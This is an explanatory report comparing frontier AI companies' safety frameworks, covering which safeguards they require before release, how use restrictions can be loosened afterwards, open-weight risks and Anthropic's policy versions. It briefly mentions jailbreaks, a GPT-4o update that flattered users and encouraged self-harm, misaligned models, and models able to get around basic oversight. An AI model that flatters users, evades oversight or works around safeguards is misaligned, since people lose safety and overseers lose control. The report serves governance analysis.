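# Safeguards required before release and restrictions on use afterwards in frontier AI release decisions

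## What separates a condition of release from a restriction on use?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time across a wide range of tasks. The companies that build such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, accept that a sufficiently capable one could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. In response, they promise to have certain protections working before they release a model, and they set rules on who may use it afterwards and for what. Company documents often list the two side by side, so anyone checking whether a company kept its word first has to distinguish them.

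Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger protection. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes a typical one from OpenAI in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), under which a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast this with a risk threshold, which directly limits harm, for instance by setting a maximum rise in the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but nine of the twelve frameworks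 in METR's comparison use capability thresholds.

A system card (some companies call it a model card) covers only one model. In it, the company describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. The card should contain the evidence that, for that model, the company kept the general promise it made in its framework.

### How the frameworks came about

The idea of tying release to safeguards is older than most of the frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) described companies committing in advance to specific mitigations at each risk threshold, and preparing to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were missing. The government offered these practices as options and required none of them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop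 the idea, summarized it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to implement them.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, as the UK government announced that day in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep risks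 below those thresholds.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. This is a dated promise, meaning a public statement that a named document or safeguard will exist by a given date or event. It seems to have had some effect. METR compared three policies in August 2024, and the March 2025 edition of its comparison added nine more and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The count was still twelve in December 2025, although four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Most of the frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, though the practice began before Seoul, with the first framework in September 2023.

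The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as the companies announce the changes publicly and give reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking the commitments, though it may break them if it does so without announcing the change.

### Two tests and four combinations

A measure that a company announces can be a release condition, a use restriction, both, or neither. It is a release condition if the company would have delayed the release without it, and a use restriction if it limits who may use the released model or for what.

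| Measure | Would release have waited? | Does it limit users? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model weights | Yes | No | Release condition only |
| Misuse classifier | Yes | Yes | Standing safeguard |
| Clause in a usage policy | No | Yes | Use restriction only |
| Research goal | No | No | Neither |

Microsoft's framework, as excerpted by METR, includes encryption of the weights among its requirements for models that score as high-risk. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Customers don't notice the encryption, and it doesn't limit what they can ask the model. METR also lists Microsoft among the companies with stated conditions for halting deployment, so Microsoft would presumably not deploy a high-risk model without this protection.

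A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Magic, a developer of coding models, gives output classifiers as one example of the mitigations that "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" once it finds a dangerous ability in testing. Such a classifier is a standing safeguard, because the release has to wait until it is ready and it then blocks some requests for as long as the model is offered.

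A usage policy is the list of things that customers agree not to do. A clause that forbids writing malware, for example, limits customers at least on paper, but a company can draft it in an afternoon without delaying a launch. The Seoul signatories also pledged "to prioritize research on societal risks" from their models. That research may be worth doing, but the pledge should not count as a safeguard of either type because it neither delays a release nor restricts users.

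Real promises are less clear-cut than the table. Many frameworks require a level of protection but leave the choice of measures open. Magic's framework, for example, describes the classifier as something the company "might employ". If Magic could reach the required level by other means, the lack of a classifier would not by itself have blocked a release. Developers also combine several imperfect safeguards, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, and this makes it hard to know which of them a release depended on.

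Wording can also make a safeguard sound like a condition of release when it is not one. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe deployment mitigations, but METR lists conditions for halting deployment in only nine. The other three are from Cohere, NVIDIA and Magic. A promise to apply safeguards does not pass the first test if it states no consequence for their absence. Magic's sentence about wide use arguably does pass, despite METR's table, because "required in order to" states a condition.

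The first test is also hard to apply from outside. When a model ships with its classifier running, an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have held it back otherwise. Only a delay offers direct evidence, and public examples are few. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, which it had planned to launch the following week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) reported. He gave no new date. The release was delayed for tests, and Altman did not name a missing safeguard.

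### Delay before release, loosening after it

The distinction matters because the two types of measure fail differently. If a release condition is not met, the model is released late. The delay costs money, which Karnofsky counts as a benefit because a company that expects to need a safeguard before launch has a reason to hire people and build it in time. The failure is also fairly visible, at least inside the company, because somebody has to decide to launch without the safeguard that the framework requires.

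A company can fix a missing or weak use restriction after release, while people go on using the model. It can also loosen restrictions by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request, admitting new groups of customers to a restricted feature, or deleting a line from the usage policy. These changes don't require a new model, so they don't require a new release decision. Three months after launch, people who read the original system card may be relying on limits that no longer apply.

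Of the texts that METR quotes, Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to addressing this. It allows external deployment only after an internal body has approved the safety case, which is the written argument that the risk is acceptable. After release, the company may update its safeguards if monitoring gives it reason to, and "material updates to a safety case" go back to that body for review. This review is a real check on loosening the safeguards, but it is internal, and the company decides which changes are material.

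Loosening a restriction can be reasonable, because a classifier that blocks too much hinders legitimate biologists and security researchers. A developer who can adjust it will probably serve them better, and can also tighten it when needed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Readers of a company's promises need to know whether it committed to keeping a restriction at a given strength or only to having one at launch.

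### The main kinds of safeguard

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) sorts current practice into work on the model itself, controls on its deployment, and pre-release tests that inform the conditions of release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of safety mitigations, which the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) sets out. They range from cleaning training data to limiting access to vetted users, with no indication of which should be in place before release. The six kinds of measure below appear in nearly all such lists, and they fare differently on the two tests.

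The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material, such as technical texts on pathogens, before the model learns from it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find it mixed. Filtering out a whole scientific domain can sharply reduce what a model knows about biological risks, and one team did it with less than 1% of the compute used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it, so a developer who discovers the problem late may have to train again from scratch. Filtering can be a condition of release, but it is hardly a restriction on use, because it changes what the model can do and sets no rule for users.

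Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline harmful requests. Users encounter these refusals directly, so when release depends on refusal training, it also serves as an ongoing safeguard. Its long-standing weakness is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists robustness as an unsolved problem for safeguards generally. Developers use classifiers partly to catch what refusal training misses.

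Monitoring means that the company's software and staff check how people use the model for patterns of abuse. It restricts nobody until the company acts on the findings, for example by closing an account. Access control limits who can use the model. A company may check customers' identities, or give a model or some of its abilities only to approved users (limited access) before opening them to the general public or to all paying customers (broad release). Such a limit can substitute for a safeguard that is not ready yet, which makes it hard to classify as either a condition of release or a restriction on use.

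Most of the other safeguards depend on the security of the weights. METR points out that deployment mitigations work only while the weights remain securely in the developer's possession. A thief who copies them gets the model without the classifier, the monitoring or the account checks.

### Why open weights remove most use restrictions

Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models appeal to customers because they offer more control. Amazon (2026), which released its model Ergo this way on 1 December, tells customers that they can run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Outside researchers also benefit because they can inspect the model itself. But the developer gives up control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how a developer that provides hosted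 access can update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. The developer can do none of these things once the model has been downloaded.

A developer can publish a classifier along with a model's weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer also loses central monitoring and account checks. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that even well-meant customisation on ordinary data can weaken it. A usage policy remains as text, but OpenAI, which attached one to gpt-oss in August 2025, acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access later. It called the document a model card rather than a "system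 card" because other people would build the systems.

Some limits on use remain after a model is released openly. A firm that hosts an open model for others can run its own classifiers, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that developers may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The original developer cannot promise these limits, because they depend on what other people choose to do or on the resources needed to use the model.

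A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's Aidan Clark wrote "This one can't be deprecated" during the July 2025 delay of the open-weight release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

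For an open-weight model, safety depends almost entirely on the decision to release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, to cause harm in biology and cybersecurity. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" threshold. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version on most of the biological tests. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set lower triggers than developers of closed models do, because no later control can make up for a mistake. Casper and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people use it, and changes the safeguards or the release plan while it still can.

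## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others require before release?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promise in writing to hold back a dangerous model until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but none promises to do so because a particular safeguard is missing. Their frameworks mention classifiers, refusal training and account checks mostly as examples of measures that might justify release, so outsiders can rarely identify a specific safeguard as a release condition.

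OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the current texts. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new Californian and European rules, and wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which the company still listed as the latest at the end of July. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, dated 7 April 2026, replaced a framework from February 2025. METR's comparison therefore covers texts that Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced.

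| Text | Release waits for | What continues afterwards | Who decides | Exceptions | Labels the two kinds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, for a model at High | A review if safeguards seem to be failing; a new assessment after major changes | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | No |
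| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk within acceptable levels | Monitoring after launch | OpenAI, with advice from the same group | Manipulation risk, which OpenAI mostly leaves to monitoring | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A finding that residual risk is acceptable | Possible updates; a review of material changes to a safety case | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Trusted testers; open weights if benefits outweigh risks; rivals' models count in the assessment | Partly, as steps before and after deployment |
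| Meta, version 2 | Mitigations "defined, implemented and validated" | Monitoring; a new report after material changes | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Lighter checks for trials on a small share of users | No |

### What release waits for

OpenAI has the plainest rule, which is that a model that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model would reach the higher Critical threshold if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development,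 whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI's detailed requirements are less uniform than its general rule. For High capability in biology, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, and these apply to large-scale use by its own staff. For self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls. If a model gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer, OpenAI could apparently meet the listed requirements just by securing the model's weights. The general rule should still apply, but the framework does not specify what safeguards would satisfy it.

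Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 (2026) adds a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Once a model reaches either kind of level for misuse, the company may deploy it externally only after its governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. At a critical level, the company also prepares a safety case. This release condition is firmer than before because version 3.1 drops the words "for example", which made the criteria for accepting a model's risk sound like illustrations in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

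Meta's change is harder to judge. Version 2 of its framework replaces the 2025 version's "Do not release" at the High threshold with "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" at the Critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may now release a High model once it has reduced the model's risk to that of a moderate one, and it acknowledges in its change log that it can now proceed at every threshold on those terms. But Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model used to qualify mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it qualifies if it could "substantially contribute to" one. More models should therefore fall under the rule, though each can still proceed if Meta mitigates its risk enough. Whether the public is better protected depends on how strictly Meta validates the mitigations.

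The companies also disagree about which risks should have a release condition. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and it applies the same approval step there. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, but argues there that monitoring after deployment is often a better response than testing a model beforehand. Google DeepMind could therefore delay a launch because of a model's ability to manipulate people, while OpenAI would mainly look for influence campaigns after launch.

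For the other risks, under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. This framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Yet its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, so the level of capability that signals such harm is no lower.

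Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, and METR includes all three in its comparison of twelve. Microsoft's has the same title as OpenAI's, *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the two are unrelated. Amazon's pre-release requirements matter more now that customers can download Ergo, because few limits on use remain effective after an open release.

### How finished a safeguard has to be

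OpenAI's procedure begins with a Capabilities Report, which compiles the results of automated tests on the model. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible routes to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. It chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a pass mark. All this goes into a Safeguards Report, a format that OpenAI adopted in parallel with Anthropic. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other terms.

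OpenAI's Safeguards Report describes "planned safeguards", while the group is supposed to judge the "safeguards in place". OpenAI presumably builds what it planned between the report and the launch, as the general rule requires, but the framework contains no separate step in which someone confirms that the planned classifier is running. Meta comes closer, since it requires mitigations to be implemented and validated and describes a mandatory company-wide review that "verifies implementation prior to launch".

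Meta is also the only one of the three to publish pass marks for safeguards. Its example for biological weapons uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. To be acceptable for external deployment, a model above the moderate threshold would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. In its example for loss of control, a model that can complete software tasks of two hours or more should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents.

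These numbers are not high, since a model could meet the BioTIER example while giving unsafe answers to six in ten attacked prompts. Meta calls the figures illustrative, may raise them for more dangerous models, and reserves the right to change the tests. Still, an outsider could compare a published result with them, which nobody can do with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" or Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". Meta's cybersecurity rule is similarly concrete. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it until it has tested the model on harder, more realistic ones.

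OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the standard open because they can't know today which safeguards a future model will need, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Google DeepMind may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches the relevant capability level, and it admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In Koessler and colleagues' terms, these companies use a capability threshold to decide when safeguards are due and something like a risk threshold to decide whether they suffice. The second threshold isn't quantified, so the public has to take the company's word that a model met it.

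The rules for securing model weights are looser than those for other safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability. In version 3.1 it raised the recommendation for misuse from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The company may still proceed below the recommended level if it considers its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Meta commits to protections for High models without qualification, but for Critical models, where theft would be worse, it commits only to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

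### Limits on users can count towards release

All three frameworks let a company satisfy a release condition partly by restricting who gets the model. OpenAI is the most explicit. To show that misuse safeguards are sufficient, it can make one or more of three claims about each route to harm:

- *Robustness:* users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
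- *Usage monitoring:* the company catches misusers before they do unacceptable damage.
- *Trust-based access:* the people who get the model will not misuse it.

Identity checks, bans and gradual release to wider groups each support a claim. They are use restrictions because they limit users. If OpenAI relied on them to approve a launch, they are also release conditions, and relaxing them later would remove part of the reason for approving the release.

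The Preparedness Framework only partly addresses this. It requires OpenAI to reassess a released model after a "significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are fine-tuning (letting customers train the model further), releasing the weights, and adding significant new features. Admitting a new class of customers or lowering a classifier's sensitivity could also qualify, but OpenAI doesn't mention either. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

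Google DeepMind also considers the scope of a deployment, since small private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large public ones. The approval concerns "the proposed external deployment", a phrase that version 3.1 of its framework added. On a strict reading, approval for a release to a few hundred customers would not cover a launch to everyone, so the limit on access would be a binding condition. However, the framework does not explicitly say that a wider launch needs a new decision.

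### What the companies promise after release

The promises become much weaker once a model is released. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it will "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It does not commit to restricting or withdrawing the model during that review. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. This is useful because it ties the approval to facts that somebody can check later, but it would be more useful if OpenAI had also stated what happens when one of those conditions is met.

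In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept its rule that material updates to a safety case go back for internal review. The rule does not cover the new tracked levels, because a model at a tracked level gets a residual risk assessment but needs no safety case. Under the text as written, its safeguards can therefore change after release without going back to the body that approved them. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where a model might be able to get around basic oversight, is a partial exception. The company promises to reassess these models periodically but does not say how often.

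Meta makes the strongest commitment of the three. Once a model crosses one of its operational thresholds, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle", which nearly defines a standing safeguard. If Meta makes minor modifications that increase a model's abilities, the modified version must keep "at least equivalent mitigations". Meta also promises to update its public report on a model promptly if it gives the model more freedom to act or changes it from closed to open. These commitments don't clearly stop Meta from loosening a filter on a model it has not modified.

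### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and is meant to propose measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

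The value of the committee's oversight is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the committee as part of the nonprofit, with a duty only to the mission. The group says the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions and can halt a release. The word "supposedly" conveys some doubt about whether the committee would use that power. The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse decisions but does not require the board's consent before a launch.

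Google DeepMind's framework refers throughout to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it. A short section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but names no office or person, so readers cannot tell whether the people who approve a deployment are independent of those who built the model.

One passage of Meta's framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, to approve a deployment. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. These two officers also assign the model's risk threshold before mitigations, so they both set the standard and decide whether the model meets it. Meta withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, to prevent them from training the models to pass those tests. None of the three frameworks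 gives anyone outside the company a veto.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's requirements include an exception for abilities that people can already get from a competitor. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

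This exception has demanding conditions, and the acknowledgment would leave a public, dated record. But another passage of the same framework lets OpenAI take competitors into account without announcing it. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that rivals appear to apply. A careless release elsewhere raises that baseline, so OpenAI's own model appears to add less risk. The group could then approve safeguards that it would have rejected a year earlier, even though the formal requirement had not changed. OpenAI does not explain how the two passages fit together.

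Google DeepMind's risk assessment may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective mitigations. If it has, Google DeepMind's own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Google DeepMind does not promise to announce that it relied on this argument, or to keep its own standard above the rival's. Meta compares its models with similar ones from other developers, but has no clause that relaxes its requirements on the basis of that comparison. Its cyber scenarios compare the cost of an attack with the cost in a world "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a competitor's reckless release does not change the baseline.

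The argument for such clauses is that restraint by one company achieves little when the danger is already public, and it deprives legitimate users of a better-protected product. Google DeepMind adds that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. But if several companies reason this way and each measures its safeguards against the weakest competitor, standards can fall step by step without anyone having decided to lower them. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, because the rival's safeguards may be weakening too. The clause also requires OpenAI to assess a competitor's safeguards, which is difficult from outside.

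### Trials, testers and open weights

Google DeepMind can skip its full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. This seems sensible, since outside testers need access to a model before anyone can decide whether to release it.

Meta's exception could reach many more people. In a "controlled deployment", Meta gives a new model to a small percentage of a product's users, often to compare it with the old one. One percent of a product with a billion users is ten million people, none of them vetted. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta first runs a preliminary assessment and adds mitigations if it finds materially more risk than before. Meta publishes its report later, with the wide release. Its general rule for High models covers "deployment",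 which includes these trials, but according to an appendix, not every requirement applies to every type of deployment.

Google DeepMind's security rules include an exception for open weights. The company may accept a lower level of security when it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". A developer that wants to publish weights needs some exception like this, since it can't also protect them from theft. But the exception means that a judgment about benefits can replace a safeguard, and the framework doesn't define how to weigh those benefits against the risks.

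### Conditions before a model reaches staff

The companies wrote their frameworks mainly for public release. Google DeepMind exempts internal use from its misuse mitigations because, it says, background checks and access restrictions already deal with insiders. It does require approval before "high-risk" internal deployments when the danger is the model's own behaviour or its ability to accelerate AI research. Version 3.0 of its framework said "large scale" instead of "high-risk", so the rule now covers small deployments with dangerous permissions and may no longer cover large but harmless ones. Meta promises to assess the risk from internal use regularly and to send summaries to authorities "as appropriate".

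OpenAI changed its approach in 2026 after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models and cited their growing cyber capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing needed for safety monitoring during development at 20%. eWeek also expected longer waits for new models because OpenAI was keeping some frontier training paused.

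Six weeks after the overhaul made the news, OpenAI had guidelines and a statement of intent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company said it believed structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

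OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies on isolated computing environments to contain the model. It tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour before and during staff use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse for external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most internal and external uses, and all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

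These reviews apply the idea of a release condition earlier, when staff first get access to a model, and they separate the stages more clearly than the Preparedness Framework does. Their standing is less clear than that of the framework, which has a version number, a change log and an amendment procedure that includes the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced the new reviews in a post on its website, and readers can't assume that the company would follow the same procedure to change them.

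### Verbs that leave the promise unclear

None of the frameworks separates conditions of release from restrictions on use. OpenAI groups safeguards by threat, with one table for malicious users and another for misaligned models. The first table includes both removing dangerous training data, which OpenAI has to do before release, and banning accounts, which only makes sense afterwards. Google DeepMind comes closest to separating the two, with numbered steps for review before deployment and for updates after it, but a single list of possible safeguards covers both steps.

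Readers have to rely on the verbs instead, and these vary within a single document. Meta writes in its introduction that it "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which could be read as a forecast, but in its table of thresholds it writes "only if", which sets a condition. Meta also writes that mitigations "should be sufficiently robust" against realistic attacks, but for chemical and biological risks it writes that it "will not deploy" a High model externally without strong evidence of robustness. Where the wordings differ, the stricter one is probably closer to what Meta meant, since it is in the passages that govern decisions.

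Small changes between versions of a framework can also matter. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, and in 2026 it removed "reliably". In 2025 it promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now it promises to review it. Both edits arguably make the framework more honest, because no process is fully reliable and a review may find nothing to change, but they also commit the company to less. In both versions, Google DeepMind only "aims" to share information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety.

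OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contained no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached Critical until the company had specified one. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

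## What replaced Anthropic's promise to hold models back?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It now promises to maintain its existing safeguards, explain its risk decisions in public, and delay a model only in two situations that depend on its competitors. These promises appear in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest published safety framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

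| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds paired with Required Safeguards; less prescriptive safeguard rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for weapons help to state programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
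| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the company's trust over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports |

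### How the promise worked up to version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic paired each capability threshold with Required Safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. A new model needed the next set of protections unless staff could make an affirmative case that it was far enough below the thresholds.

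Anthropic calls these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 had two parts, a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Under the deployment standard, a model for general access had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to break its safeguards, but for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring.

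An interim clause applied when a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not implement immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures if these gave the same level of assurance. For instance, Anthropic might block the model's answers in a dangerous field or switch users to a weaker model for questions in that field. If no interim measure was good enough, the company had to withdraw the model until it met the standard.

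A footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to lower the Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Apart from that exception, the Required Safeguards were clearly conditions for release, because the text set out what would happen if they were missing.

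### ASL-3 in May 2025

The mechanism operated once in full view. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published "non-binding descriptions" of the ASL-3 protections it was building. The plan for deployment had four layers:

- access controls suited to the expected users;
- classifiers that check requests and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations more closely;
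- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for earlier models, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard. The new protections included Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which would slow any theft of them.

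This is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic built, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would have held the model back. The protections were ready on launch day, so the company never had to choose between delaying the release and breaking its promise. It had also narrowed the security standard eight days before launch, when version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users jailbreaking the model, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal it.

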